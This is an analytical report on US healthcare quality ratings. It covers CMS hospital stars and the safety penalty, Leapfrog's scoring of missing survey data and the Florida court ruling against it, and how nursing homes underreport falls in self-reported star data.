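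When a hospital is missing a domain, the remaining domains count for more of its rating. If it reports neither safety nor patient experience, the weights of mortality and readmission rise from 22% to 39% each, and the weight of timely and effective care rises from 12% to 21%. Two hospitals that report the same domains may still be rated on largely different measures, because each could report three readmission measures that the other doesn't. More than 60% of critical access hospitals reported fewer than half of the available measures.

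Ratings based on so few measures are unstable. When KNG Health applied the new method to data for both 2020 and 2021, 60% of all hospitals kept their rating and 36% moved by one star. Among hospitals that reported less than a quarter of the measures, nearly one in four moved by two stars or more. This last figure compares old-method ratings for 2020 with new-method ratings for 2021, so the change of method probably explains some of the movement.

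CMS created the peer groups to deal with this problem, and they separate quite different kinds of hospital. In 2026, according to CMS, 78% of the 2,277 hospitals in the five-domain group had at least 100 beds, compared with 7% of the 749 in the four-domain group. Hospitals in the four-domain group usually lack the safety domain, and only 48 of them reported at least three safety measures. Hospitals generally can't choose to report more, because CMS leaves out any measure for which a hospital has too few cases to give a reliable figure.

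CMS doesn't publish a hospital's peer group, partly because a panel of patients and families advised that it would confuse people. Two hospitals in the same county can therefore both show four stars when one earned them against large hospitals on all five domains and the other against small hospitals with hardly any data on infections. Comparing similar hospitals within each peer group does little to help a patient choose between hospitals in different groups.

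The American Hospital Association would prefer CMS to explore scoring hospitals on individual topics instead of giving an overall rating. That would end the arguments about domain weights and show where scores are missing, but a hospital with too few cases for an infection measure would still have no infection score. The association also suggests replacing measures of rare events with more reliable ones, which would help more small hospitals if someone can find such measures.

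### Five stars with poor safety

The 2021 method also lets good scores in other domains offset a poor safety score. A hospital with a safety score of −0.8 loses 0.176 points from its total, but it can make up that loss by scoring about 0.23 in each of the other four domains. Some hospitals in the worst quarter of the country for safety therefore received five stars.

According to HFMA, the association of health care finance managers, 695 rated hospitals were in the lowest quarter for safety in the 2024 data. Only 14 of them (2%) had five stars, compared with about 10% of all rated hospitals in 2025. So the average was already keeping most hospitals with poor safety scores out of the top rating.

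In November 2025 CMS adopted a penalty in two stages. In 2026, a hospital that reports at least three safety measures and is in the lowest quarter for safety can get no more than four stars. From 2027, any such hospital loses one star unless it has only one. RISE Health's *CMS drops 2026 OPPS Proposed Rule* explains that the second stage replaces the first, so no hospital falls from five stars to three.

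Of the two stages, the one-star reduction would have lowered far more hospitals' ratings than the cap. Mondaq's *CMS updates pay price rules and adds new quality steps for 2026* reports CMS estimates, based on 2024 data, that the cap would have lowered the ratings of 14 of 2,847 hospitals and the one-star reduction would have lowered those of 459, or 16%.

CMS's case for the penalty starts from the principle "do no harm." A patient who sees five stars will reasonably assume that the hospital isn't among the worst at preventing infections and surgical complications. An average can't guarantee this, even if safety is given more weight, because high enough scores in other domains can still offset poor safety. CMS also argues that hospitals have room to improve, since none of the safety measures is close to the point where nearly all hospitals do well. It answers the worry that safety would crowd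 out the other domains by pointing out that a hospital with poor safety can still earn four stars.

These arguments support the cap better than they support the reduction. CMS's stated concern was that hospitals could hold the highest rating despite poor safety, but 445 of the 459 hospitals that the reduction would have affected had between two and four stars. If a three-star hospital has a poor safety score, that score has already lowered its average, and from 2027 the reduction lowers its rating again. CMS can still defend this if it thinks that safety's 22% weight in the average is too low, but that is a different argument from the one about misleading top ratings.

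Another objection is that some hospitals will always be in the lowest quarter, even if every hospital halves its infections. CMS concedes that a hospital can improve overall and still end up with a lower rating, but defends the relative standard as one that catches only hospitals clearly behind national trends. That defense is doubtful near the cutoff, where a single infection might decide whether a hospital loses a whole star.

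The safety score is also a weak basis for a penalty, because the analysis by Nerenz and colleagues suggested that its measures don't track one underlying quality. A hospital with excellent infection control can lose a star for safety because its surgical complications put it in the lowest quarter, while one with few surgical complications can lose a star because of its infections. A penalty for specific failures, such as an infection rate above a fixed limit, would give hospitals and patients more information, although someone would have to justify each limit.

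The penalty also doesn't apply to many hospitals. In 2026, only 2,359 of the 3,203 rated hospitals reported the three safety measures needed for it to apply. The other 844, about a quarter, are mostly small hospitals in the four-domain group. Exempting them makes statistical sense, because two measures are a poor basis for a penalty. But a hospital that reports only two safety measures keeps all its stars even if it scores badly on both, while a hospital with bad scores on three may lose a star.

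CMS has also decided not to mark the ratings that the cap has lowered, either on its public website or in its reports to hospitals. A hospital can work out whether the cap applied by comparing its total score with the published range for five stars. Anyone able to run CMS's published code can do the same. But a patient sees only four stars, and can't tell the hospital from one with good safety and mediocre survey scores. This is a strange choice for a rule intended to stop patients from being misled about safety, and a short note beside the stars would fix it.

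### The 2026 ratings and the plan for 2027

CMS scheduled the first ratings under the cap for May 13, 2026. The number of five-star hospitals rose to 385, from 291 the year before, even though the cap held 15 hospitals at four stars. Without it there would have been 400. The whole distribution moved up a little:

| Stars | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 291 (10%) | 385 (12%) |
| 4 | 767 (27%) | 953 (30%) |
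| 3 | 939 (33%) | 991 (31%) |
| 2 | 661 (23%) | 670 (21%) |
| 1 | 233 (8%) | 204 (6%) |

This isn't proof of better care, because k-means doesn't fix the share of hospitals at each rating, so the number with five stars can rise when scores merely cluster differently. Besides the new survey items, CMS also added a measure of deaths across the whole hospital and dropped two measures from timely and effective care. The new death measure gave 404 rated hospitals the third mortality measure they needed for that domain to count toward their peer group. Of these, 89 would otherwise have had no rating, and 257 moved from the three-domain group to the four-domain group.

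The four-domain group grew from 515 hospitals to 749, and its five-star hospitals increased from 36 to 86. The five-domain group gained 51 five-star hospitals, and the three-domain group lost seven. So about half of the increase in five-star hospitals came from the four-domain group, where 94% of hospitals report too few safety measures for the cap to apply. CMS set out that year to make safety count for more, but many of the new five-star ratings went to hospitals for which it has little safety data.

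Of the 2,853 hospitals rated in both years, 53% kept their stars, 29% rose and 18% fell. Only 139, about 5%, moved by two stars or more, which fits the finding that large moves are uncommon. The ratings were steadier than one might expect, given that reasonable alternative methods would reclassify half of all hospitals. But stability is easier to achieve when CMS keeps most of the method the same from year to year, so a steady rating can still depend heavily on the choices behind it.

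CMS sets the star method through its yearly rule on outpatient payments, so the 2027 rule was a chance to change the one-star reduction before it took effect. CMS's *Calendar Year 2027 Hospital Outpatient Prospective Payment System (OPPS)* (2026), a fact sheet from July 2, opens by mentioning a proposal to update the star ratings to emphasize safety but gives no details. Ropes & Gray's *CMS Issues Proposed Calendar Year 2027 Payment Rules* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists no such change among the quality proposals, which mainly concern a colonoscopy measure and advance care planning. The sentence in the fact sheet may be left over from the previous year, when CMS proposed the penalty.

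CMS issued the final rule on November 3, 2026. *CMS' final 2027 outpatient pay rule brings hospitals little relief on 340B* (Muoio, 2026) reports that the rule largely kept the payment changes hospitals opposed, with some softening, but this doesn't establish what happened to the star ratings. The last clearly documented plan dates from November 2025, and under it hospitals in the lowest quarter for safety lose a star in 2027.

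## Private hospital grades: raters that disagree, and Leapfrog's scoring of missing data

Private organizations also grade American hospitals, and a patient who looks up several ratings will often get conflicting answers. *National Hospital Ratings Systems Share Few Common Scores and May Generate Confusion Instead of Clarity* (Austin, Jha and colleagues, 2015) compared four of these raters: U.S. News, Healthgrades, Consumer Reports and the Leapfrog Group, a nonprofit that employers and other large buyers of health care founded in 2000. No hospital was a top performer on all four. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one rater considered a top performer, only 10% were rated as highly by another.

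Four years later, in *Rating the Raters* (2019), another group of researchers, including Bilimoria and Birkmeyer, gave U.S. News a B, Medicare's stars a C, Leapfrog a C− and Healthgrades a D+. They objected to limited data, weak auditing and a lack of formal peer review, among other things. Their grades are also expert judgments, and they faced the same problem of deciding what should count.

Johns Hopkins Hospital shows how far apart the ratings can be. In 2019 it was third in the country at U.S. News, had a B from Leapfrog and got three of five stars from Medicare. Favoritism doesn't explain the B, since Leapfrog's own advisors on method work at Johns Hopkins, according to The Leapfrog Group's *How Safe is Your Hospital?*

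The raters disagree partly because they measure different things. U.S. News mainly tries to identify hospitals for patients with difficult conditions, and counts a hospital's reputation among specialists. Leapfrog looks only at safety, and Medicare averages many kinds of ordinary care. Someone with a rare cancer could sensibly follow U.S. News, while someone having a hip replaced follows Leapfrog. The raters can disagree without any of them being wrong, but a patient who sees "third", "B" and "three stars" has no easy way to know that each grade measures something different.

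Disagreement is more worrying when the question stays the same, as when Barclay and colleagues used Medicare's own data and reclassified about half of hospitals. Some of the gap between Hopkins's three stars and its B may also come from the latent variable model, which Medicare still used in 2019. We can't tell from the three published grades alone how much comes from the model and how much from a real difference between safety and other kinds of care.

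### How Leapfrog fills the gaps

Leapfrog has published its Hospital Safety Grade, a letter from A to F, since 2012 and updates it every spring and fall. An order of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2026), issued in a lawsuit over the grades, describes the method in unusual detail. The grade combines 22 measures. Ten are outcomes, such as infections and falls, and make up half of the score. The other half comes from twelve measures of structure and process, meaning a hospital's equipment, staff and routines.

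Ten of the 22 measures come from Medicare data, and the other twelve come from a voluntary hospital survey. When a hospital doesn't answer the survey, Leapfrog can replace five of those twelve with Medicare figures, and it leaves out three on "safe practices", such as leadership and nursing. The remaining four have no other source: computerized drug orders, bar codes for checking medication, physician staffing in intensive care, and hand hygiene.

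Leapfrog imputes these four. Otherwise it could not grade hospitals that ignore the survey, because they would lack seven measures and its rules allow at most six to be missing.

Before fall 2024, when a hospital's score on a measure was missing, Leapfrog reused an earlier score if the hospital had one from the previous four rounds of grades, roughly two years. For intensive care staffing, it went back five rounds. If there was no earlier score, Leapfrog gave the hospital the average of similar hospitals on drug orders, bar codes and hand hygiene. On intensive care staffing, it already gave a low score to hospitals that had an intensive care unit but no earlier score.

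In fall 2024 Leapfrog made both steps harsher. It reused an earlier score only if that score came from the last two rounds. Otherwise the hospital got the lowest score any participating hospital had on each of the four measures: 15 points out of 100 for drug orders, 25 for bar codes, 5 for intensive care staffing and 15 for hand hygiene. The points were meant as credit for having at least some system or policy. The four scores add up to 60 out of 400, while the average participant in spring 2025 had 362. No participant had the lowest score on all four measures.

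These four measures also count for more when a hospital doesn't participate. In a participant's grade, the structure and process half consists of 15% for Medicare measures, 24% for the four survey measures and 11% for safe practices. A nonparticipant has no safe practices score, so Leapfrog spreads that 11% over the rest, and the weight of the four measures becomes 24 ÷ (24 + 15) × 50%, or about 31%. Medicare rescales weights in a similar way when a hospital lacks a domain. This is fairly neutral when the remaining scores are real, but Leapfrog gave extra weight to scores that it had itself assigned.

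Five Florida hospitals owned by the for-profit chain Tenet Healthcare had last answered the survey in 2021. Their grades before and after the change were:

| Hospital | Spring 2024 | Fall 2024 | Spring 2025 | Fall 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delray | D | F | F | F |
| Good Samaritan | C | F | D | D |
| Palm Beach Gardens | C | F | F | D |
| St. Mary's | C | D | D | D |
| West Boca | D | D | F | D |

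These grades come from the table in the court's order. The order's text instead lists a D for Good Samaritan and an F for West Boca in fall 2024. According to the table, four of the five hospitals' grades dropped when the method changed, and West Boca's dropped six months later.

But the timing doesn't prove that the new scores caused every drop, since Leapfrog also updates its other data. At the trial, each side's expert estimated the effect, and they reached opposite conclusions. Leapfrog's expert removed the four measures, moved their weight to the measures with real data, and found that the hospitals' poor grades stayed the same. The hospitals' expert gave them the average score on all seven missing structure and process measures, including the safe practices, and found that the new rule did make a difference. This was another disagreement about imputation. Removing a measure assumes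 that a hospital is about as good on it as on everything else, while using the average assumes that it is as good on it as other hospitals, which is much more favorable to a hospital with poor results elsewhere.

### The court's reasoning

The hospitals sued in April 2025 under Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. On March 6, 2026, after a five-day trial, Judge Donald Middlebrooks of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida ruled for them. He accepted that the experts had not settled whether the four scores changed the grades, though he thought the evidence favored the hospitals. He considered that question largely irrelevant because the legal test was whether Leapfrog's practice was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and cause injury. Even a hospital that deserved its F could therefore win.

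The judge found the practice deceptive because Leapfrog told the public that the grade showed how safe a hospital was, "not whether they complete the Leapfrog Survey". Its website marked some missing results with a question mark, but showed the assigned scores on the same kind of gauge as real ones. A footnote explained that Leapfrog had assigned a score, but the hospitals' marketing expert needed 23 clicks to reach it. About 3% of visitors to the five hospitals' pages opened the document that described the method. Leapfrog also called the method peer-reviewed, which the judge found false, and cited a national expert panel that had discussed the options but never voted on the change.

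He also found it unfair, because Leapfrog used the grades to pressure hospitals into answering. Leah Binder, Leapfrog's chief executive, had written that assigning the lowest score would be "a major incentive to report to the survey". Patrick Romano, a physician on the expert panel, called it a "backdoor approach to penalizing nonparticipation" and advised Leapfrog to penalize hospitals openly if that was its goal. Romano's institution, UC Davis, had received a D, which he blamed mostly on its failure to answer. Participation was 64% in 2023 and rose from 73% to 79% after the change.

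The judge's order lists patients leaving or avoiding the hospitals among the harms to them. One man with an open finger fracture went elsewhere against medical advice after his daughter read the grade. Much of this evidence came from the hospitals' own executives, who also blamed the grades for a fall in walk-in patients. Their figures can't rule out other causes, but the judge only had to find that harm was likely, not measure how much of the decline Leapfrog caused.

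His injunction ordered Leapfrog to withdraw the five hospitals' last three grades and send corrections to everyone who had paid to license them. It also bars Leapfrog from grading these hospitals with any method that lowers a grade for missing data. That ban goes much further than the finding of deception required. If the problem was that patients couldn't tell an assigned score from a real one, a prominent notice might have fixed it. The judge thought that even an obvious zero would wrongly suggest poor care, and that Leapfrog had no right to punish hospitals for keeping their data private.

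### Leapfrog's defense

Leapfrog's main argument was that a hospital's failure to report is evidence about its results. Its staff believed that a hospital with good results would want to report them, and that at some point one has to assume that a hospital that doesn't report has something to hide. Under the old rule, a hospital well below average on hand hygiene could skip the survey and receive the average score of the hospitals that completed it. Leapfrog called this an undeserved benefit.

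Economists call a version of this argument unraveling, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom described in separate papers in 1981. Suppose buyers treat every silent seller as average. Better-than-average sellers then have a reason to disclose their quality. Once they do, the sellers still silent are worse than average, so buyers lower their estimate. The best of the remaining sellers disclose next, and so on until only the worst stay silent and buyers are right to assume the worst about them.

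The result depends on disclosure taking no effort, though. Binder testified that the survey takes two weeks of staff time, and Leapfrog's program manager said that it demands "a tremendous amount of resources". The Florida hospitals said they stopped completing it during the Covid-19 pandemic to save staff time. When disclosure takes effort, some good hospitals won't report either, and the best guess for a hospital that doesn't report is between the average and the worst. Leapfrog could have tried to estimate where, for example by checking how hospitals that joined or left the survey had scored, but the judge found that it had done no analysis linking non-reporting to poor results on these measures. When the five hospitals last reported, in 2021, they had 370 out of 400 points on the four measures, which is slightly above the 2025 average and six times what Leapfrog later assigned them. However,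 a score from 2021 is weak evidence about hand hygiene in 2024.

Leapfrog has a stronger case about the hospitals' overall safety. In *Statement from Leapfrog President and CEO Leah Binder on the Tenet Healthcare* (2026), Binder calls the disputed scores a "nuance" that probably didn't change the grades, and accuses the judge of ignoring Leapfrog and Medicare data showing harm to patients. Delray and West Boca did have Ds in spring 2024, under the more generous rule. Stet News' *Tenet’s 5-star court victory belies 1-star federal ratings* (2026) reports that all five hospitals also had low ratings from HealthLocator, which the Mayo Clinic runs. Raters often use the same Medicare data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the missing survey probably wasn't the hospitals' only problem.

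### Who pays the rater

The judge also found that Leapfrog had a business interest. Insurers and others pay to use its data, and in 2022 their contracts ranged from $7,500 to $252,607. An internal document recommended raising survey participation so that customers would see the data as the most complete available, which would help Leapfrog defend its prices. The judge concluded that Leapfrog had apparently put revenue ahead of accurate grades, but didn't object to the licensing itself.

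Bannow (2026) reports in *Leapfrog Group’s legal defeat underscores challenges of rating hospital quality* that most of Leapfrog's revenue comes from the hospitals it grades, which pay to use logos and other materials that promote their scores. Leapfrog's founders had expected large employers to fund it, but that plan failed. U.S. News and Healthgrades sell similar licenses. A rater that relies on these sales needs many hospitals with grades worth advertising, and has little to lose by being hard on hospitals that don't take part. In spring 2025, 902 of the hospitals that answered Leapfrog's survey had an A and none had an F. Participants may really be safer, but the same result would also benefit a rater that depended on selling logos.

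Bannow also reports that Leapfrog sells consulting to hospitals that want better scores. Binder says in *Leapfrog Group’s legal battle over hospital report cards* (Southwick, 2026) that Leapfrog has never sold such services.

None of this shows that money was the motive for the 2024 change. Higher participation served Leapfrog's mission of openness as well as its sales, so either could have motivated the decision. This is partly why the conflict of interest is hard for outsiders to police.

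### After the ruling

The injunction covered five hospitals, but Leapfrog stopped grading all hospitals that hadn't answered the survey. In spring 2026 it left about 450 without a grade, according to WUSF's *Federal judge denies Leapfrog Group's appeal of decision on hospital safety grades* (2026). The number of Ds dropped from 224 in fall 2025 to 55, and Fs from 22 to 5, as Fierce Healthcare's *Leapfrog Group's latest safety grades have far fewer low scores since removal* reports. Better care can't explain most of that drop, because Leapfrog was no longer grading many of the hospitals that had received low grades.

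The same figures cast some doubt on the judge's statement that the new rule made a passing grade almost impossible without the survey. Only 246 hospitals nationwide got a D or F in fall 2025. If Leapfrog graded all of the roughly 450 hospitals then, at least 200 of them got a C or better. Some may still have been using recent survey scores, so the penalty was probably harsher than this comparison suggests.

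Leapfrog appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, arguing that the First Amendment protects its grades as opinions (Mayer, 2026, *Leapfrog appeals judge's ruling for South Florida hospitals over safety grades*). Binder warns that if the ruling stands, any business could sue over a bad review, whether from Yelp or the credit rater Moody's. News organizations have backed Leapfrog and see large consequences for the press, Law360 reports in *Media Backs Hospital Ratings Co. in 1st Amendment Dispute*. Barak Richman, a law professor whom Bannow interviewed, thinks the judge misapplied a law meant to protect buyers from sellers, since Leapfrog was evaluating the sellers. The judge reasoned that hospitals, insurers and others also use the grades and so can be consumers of them.

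The free-speech argument seems strongest for the grade itself, because experts differ on how much hand hygiene should count and how suspicious to be of a hospital that skips the survey. It's much weaker for the statements about the grade, because whether a method was peer reviewed, or whether skipping a survey can lower a score, is a matter of fact. An appeals court could uphold the judge on those statements and still find that he went too far in dictating the method.

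In March, Binder said Leapfrog would introduce a new method for hospitals that don't take part in its survey with the fall 2026 grades. The Leapfrog Group (2026) released those grades on November 18, for "most" general hospitals. Two days later, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued Leapfrog and Binder in state court. *Florida Sues Leapfrog Over 'Bogus' Grades Given West Boca, Delray Hospitals* (2026) reports that by then Leapfrog had stopped grading hospitals that don't take part "absent further judicial order".

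The state repeats much of the hospitals' case and adds claims about money. It alleges that Binder approved the 2024 change about two weeks after learning that Leapfrog was heading for a shortfall of roughly $540,000. Licenses to advertise grades cost hospitals between $6,700 and $29,900 a year and brought in more than $4 million in fiscal 2025. The state also accuses Leapfrog of soliciting donations for 19 months after Florida refused to renew its charity registration. It seeks restitution and penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation, or $15,000 where the victims were older people. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state can prove the timing of the 2024 change, that would be better evidence of a financial motive than anything in the March order, although the timing could still be a coincidence.

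### What each rule rewards

Leapfrog has used four ways of scoring missing data, and anyone who grades AI companies that didn't answer a survey faces the same choice. On a hypothetical measure, participants average 90 points and the lowest scores 15. Two hospitals don't report. Both scored 95 when they last did, but if they reported now, one would score 50 and the other 98.

| Rule for silent hospitals | Score given | Hospital that would get 50 | Hospital that would get 98 |
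|---|---|---|---|
| Average of participants | 90 | Gains 40 | Loses 8 |
| Lowest participant's score | 15 | Loses 35 | Loses 83 |
| Last known score | 95 | Gains 45 | Loses 3 |
| Not rated | None | Avoids a bad score | Loses a good score |

Filling in missing data with the average of the hospitals that reported is the easiest rule to defend if the data are missing by accident, for example because a form got lost. But when hospitals choose whether to report, weak ones can get a better score by not reporting. The problem grows over time, because the average rises as weak hospitals stop reporting, and so does the score given to those that don't report.

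Giving non-reporting hospitals the lowest score removes that reward and gives every hospital a reason to report. But it hurts good non-reporting hospitals more than bad ones, and makes the two look identical to patients. The penalty works best when reporting takes little effort and hospitals clearly have a duty to report. When the survey is voluntary and takes two weeks, it also punishes hospitals for being short of staff.

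A hospital's last known score at least reflects its own results. But using it rewards hospitals that report in a good year and then stop, so the time limit matters a great deal. Leapfrog's decision to cut that limit from four rounds to two was sensible, but would have been easier to defend if Leapfrog hadn't introduced the lowest possible scores for missing data at the same time.

Leaving a hospital unrated avoids inventing a number, but a hospital that expects a D can now avoid the grade by ignoring the survey. A consultant quoted by Healthcare Brew (2026) worried that more hospitals would drop out for this reason, but Leapfrog reported record participation in its 2026 survey. A strong hospital now has to answer if it wants an A to advertise, and Leapfrog has added "full transparency" badges for hospitals that complete every section, according to Twenter. Total participation could still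 rise while the worst hospitals leave, so a better test will be how many hospitals with low grades answer again next year.

In a peer-reviewed paper from 2013, Leapfrog's expert panel originally wanted to grade hospitals on what was known about them, with "no penalties for missing data". A rater could do that and still show that data is missing by printing the range of grades that the missing answers allow. In 2024, Palm Beach Gardens got a C when Leapfrog assumed average results on most of the missing measures and an F when it assumed the lowest. Delray got a D and an F under the same two assumptions. The other data changed a little between the two rounds, so these ranges are approximate, but patients could have seen from them that Palm Beach Gardens's grade depended heavily on what it hadn't reported, while Delray looked poor either way.

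## Nursing home stars: ratings built on self-reported data

Nursing homes, unlike the hospitals Leapfrog grades, must report data for their ratings, but for years CMS checked little of what they sent. Medicare's star ratings for nursing homes began in December 2008, a year after Senator Ron Wyden asked at a hearing why it was easier to shop for a washing machine than for a nursing home. Each home gets an overall rating of one to five stars, plus separate stars for health inspections, staffing and quality measures such as falls and pressure ulcers. Inspectors supplied the health inspection results, while the homes themselves supplied the staffing and quality data.

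### From inspection stars to overall stars

CMS's *Design for Care Compare Nursing Home Five-Star Quality Rating System* (2023) explains how inspections are scored. Inspectors arrive unannounced about once a year and spend several days in the home. Each problem they find adds points, from 4 for an isolated problem that could have caused more than minimal harm to as many as 175 for a widespread one that puts residents in immediate danger. Problems found in complaint investigations also count. In each state, the 10% of homes with the fewest points get five stars, the 20% with the most get one, and CMS divides the rest evenly among two, three and four. CMS ranks homes by state because states inspect differently.

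The overall rating starts from the inspection stars. CMS adds a star if the home has five stars for staffing and subtracts a star if it has only one staffing star. It then does the same for quality measures. The total can't go above five or below one, and a home with one inspection star can gain only one star.

A nursing home with a middling three stars for inspections gains one star if it has five stars for staffing and another if it has five stars for quality measures. Its overall rating is then five stars, the same as that of a home whose inspection results were among the best in the state. If it had one star in each of those two domains instead, its overall rating would be one star. Until July 2022, four stars for staffing were enough to earn the extra star.

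A nursing home gains most by scoring just above certain thresholds. In *Five-star ratings for sub-par service*, Han, Yaraghi and Gopal (2016) followed one randomly chosen home through 2009. In July, its quality measures rose from one star to two, and its overall rating rose from three stars to four. In October, its quality measures reached three stars, but its overall rating did not change.

Families respond to these stars, so higher ratings are worth money to nursing homes. Han and colleagues calculated that California homes with three stars overall made an average profit of $10.44 per resident per day, while homes with five stars made $16.88. For a home with 100 residents, the difference comes to about $235,000 a year. The stars didn't necessarily cause the whole difference, since a well-run home may be both better and more profitable.

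### Rising stars in California

Self-reported scores can rise because care improved, because staff learned to fill in the forms to the home's advantage, or because the home reported false data. Han and colleagues looked for false reporting in data on 1,219 California homes from 2009 to 2013. The share of homes with four or five stars rose from about 40% to 60% for quality measures and from 35% to 55% overall. Staffing stars also rose, but the distribution of inspection stars didn't change.

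This contrast is weak evidence because CMS grades inspections on a curve. The share of homes with five inspection stars therefore stays about the same whether care improves or gets worse.

The researchers also found that stars in the three domains correlated at only about 0.2 in the same year, and that self-reported stars had a slightly negative correlation (−0.094) with the next year's inspection stars. They interpret this as a sign of inflation. It could be, but Medicare's hospital measures also correlate weakly across domains, and a well-staffed nursing home can still have a dirty kitchen.

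Their complaints test is more convincing. Among homes with five stars overall, those that also had five inspection stars averaged 2.4 complaints, while those that had risen from three inspection stars averaged 4.1. Homes that had three inspection stars and stayed at three overall averaged 4.6, and the differences among homes with three inspection stars weren't statistically significant. Families could therefore learn little from the extra stars about how many complaints to expect.

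Part of that result comes from how the ratings are calculated, though, because the inspection score already includes some of the same complaints. Homes with four inspection stars were also an exception. Those that gained a fifth star had significantly fewer complaints than those that didn't, so some of the gains probably reflected better care.

To estimate how many homes inflate their reports, Han and colleagues picked out 1,345 yearly records that they considered honest. In these, the overall rating was no higher than the inspection rating, and complaints were below the median for homes with similar self-reported stars. They used these records to build a model that predicts a home's stars from its size, ownership, financial incentive and similar facts. They then applied the model to the other 3,033 records and flagged those with more stars than the upper limit of its 95% confidence interval,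 which came to 184 records, or 6%. With a 90% interval, the number rose to 379, or 12.5%. The version published in a journal in 2018 put the share of inflating homes at 6% to 8.5%, according to HealthExec's *How nursing homes may be gaming Medicare star ratings*.

The model can misclassify homes, so these figures are not a rate of fraud. The "honest" group leaves out every home that gained a star, including homes that earned it by hiring more nurses, so the model may flag some excellent homes. It can also miss dishonest homes, because one that exaggerated just enough to avoid losing a star could count as honest.

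### Checking falls against hospital bills

When a nursing home resident breaks a hip in a fall, the hospital bills Medicare for the treatment, which creates a record outside the home. *Assessment of nursing home reporting of major injury falls for quality measurement* (Sanghavi, Pan and Caudry, 2020) used such bills to check the Minimum Data Set, the assessment form that nursing home staff fill in for each resident and that CMS uses to calculate its falls measure. The researchers found 150,828 serious falls between 2011 and 2015 in which a resident went from a nursing home to a hospital and then returned to the same home. The homes had every chance to know about these falls, but they reported 57.5% of them.

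Homes left out different shares of their falls, so the published rates are a poor way for families to compare them. Fall rates based on hospital bills had a correlation of only 0.22 with the published rates. *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* (Sanghavi and Chen, 2023) compared homes that reported less than half of their long-term residents' serious falls with homes that reported at least 80%. Hospital admissions for falls were almost the same in the two groups, at 1.2 and 1.3 per 100 residents. But the homes that reported less looked considerably safer, with a published fall rate of 2.6%, compared with 3.7% for the others.

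The inspector general of the federal health department later ran a similar check on falls from July 2022 to June 2023. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) counted 42,236 serious falls that put a resident in the hospital, and homes had not reported 18,369 of them. For-profit homes did not report 45%, nonprofits 39% and government homes 33%. The share varied more between states, from 21% in South Dakota to 64% in Washington, DC. One large New York home with five stars reported three of its 13 such falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%.

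Homes with the lowest published fall rates, 2% or less, failed to report almost two-thirds of the falls that the inspector general found, while homes with rates of 5% or more failed to report about a third. This doesn't show that the first group was hiding falls, because underreporting for any reason lowers the published rate. If two homes each have five serious falls per 100 residents and one reports only two of them, its published rate will be 2%. For a family, then, a very low published rate may mean only that the home keeps poor records. The same pattern appears in home care, where agencies failed to report 55% of serious falls, according to HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* (2023).

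### Carelessness or concealment?

Hospital bills can show that a report is missing, but not why. In the study by Sanghavi and colleagues, the strongest reason for suspicion comes from another question on the same form, about falls in the month before a resident arrived. Homes recorded 94.3% of those falls, even though they had happened somewhere else. Staff seem to report falls accurately when nobody can blame the home.

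A more innocent explanation is that these residents had recently been in the hospital because of the fall, so it was probably prominent in their paperwork. Homes recorded only 33% to 44% of falls that had happened two to six months before arrival, depending on the group of residents. They had no more reason to hide these older falls than the recent ones, so staff can evidently leave out many falls without any motive.

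The inspector general found that homes failed to report 27% of falls among residents who had stayed more than 100 days and 54% among those with shorter stays. If homes were hiding falls to protect their ratings, we would expect the opposite, because only falls among long-term residents count toward the stars. There is also little sign that a distinct group of homes conceals everything. Sanghavi and Chen found that in states where homes reported a larger share of their falls, they tended to report a smaller share of their serious pressure ulcers.

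Hiding falls doesn't raise a home's score much, either. Under the 2023 rules, a home that moves from the worst fifth to the best fifth on falls gains 80 of the 2,300 points for quality measures. The four-star band is 180 points wide, so the gain changes the star rating only for homes already close to a boundary. This may be why homes with five stars overall and homes with one star left out nearly the same share of falls (45% and 43%).

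Some homes recorded the fall but not the injury. Among white long-term residents, homes recorded a fall in 82.8% of the cases that Sanghavi and colleagues examined, but a major injury in only 64.5%. Homes have 14 days to submit the form and can correct it afterward, so they can add a broken hip even if nobody knew about it when a nurse sent the resident to the hospital.

The evidence suggests that much of the underreporting starts as carelessness, and managers have little reason to fix it because it makes their home look better. This is less serious than fraud, but it makes the published fall rates just as inaccurate.

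### What the stars still tell families

The overall rating still has some value even though the fall rates are unreliable. CMS limits how far a home with one inspection star can rise because, it says, self-reports shouldn't greatly outweigh what trained inspectors saw. This structure seems to help. In the data from Sanghavi and Chen, homes that reported few of their falls had slightly more stars for quality measures than homes that reported most of them (3.69 against 3.52), but fewer for inspections and staffing, and so fewer overall (3.08 against 3.22). However, inspections aren't fully independent of self-reports, because inspectors partly use the self-reported measures to decide where to look.

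The quality measures have also become less dependent on self-reports. After 2016, CMS added five measures covering hospital stays, emergency visits and successful returns home. These are based on Medicare bills, so a home can't improve its score on them by leaving a box blank. Under the 2023 rules, they carried about 41% of the available points.

The evidence is mixed on whether overall stars match independent outcomes. In 2014, 53% of the homes with the highest fall rates, as calculated from hospital bills, had four or five stars overall, compared with 47% of those with the lowest. These rates were not adjusted for how frail or mobile residents were, and a home that keeps people walking may have more falls. In the inspector general's figures for 2022 and 2023, however, homes with fewer stars and lower staffing had higher rates of serious falls, according to *OIG Reports Examine Trends in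 Nursing Home Fall Incidents and Underreporting*, a summary by the law firm AGG.

Sanghavi and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Neuman, Wirtalla and Werner that found no consistent link between self-reported measures, such as pain or pressure ulcers, and patients' risk of dying or returning to the hospital. Staffing measures have better support, since CMS cites research linking both low staffing and high turnover to worse care. The stars are probably most informative where they rely least on what homes report about their own residents.

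### Payroll records and audits

Staffing was the easiest domain to repair because homes already keep payroll records. Under the old system, a home reported its staffing at the time of its inspection, so it could bring in extra nurses for those weeks and report them truthfully. Since 2018, CMS has based the staffing stars on daily payroll data that homes submit every quarter. Sanghavi and colleagues report that Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski compared the two sources in 2019 and found discrepancies, along with evidence that homes had manipulated staffing around inspectors' visits.

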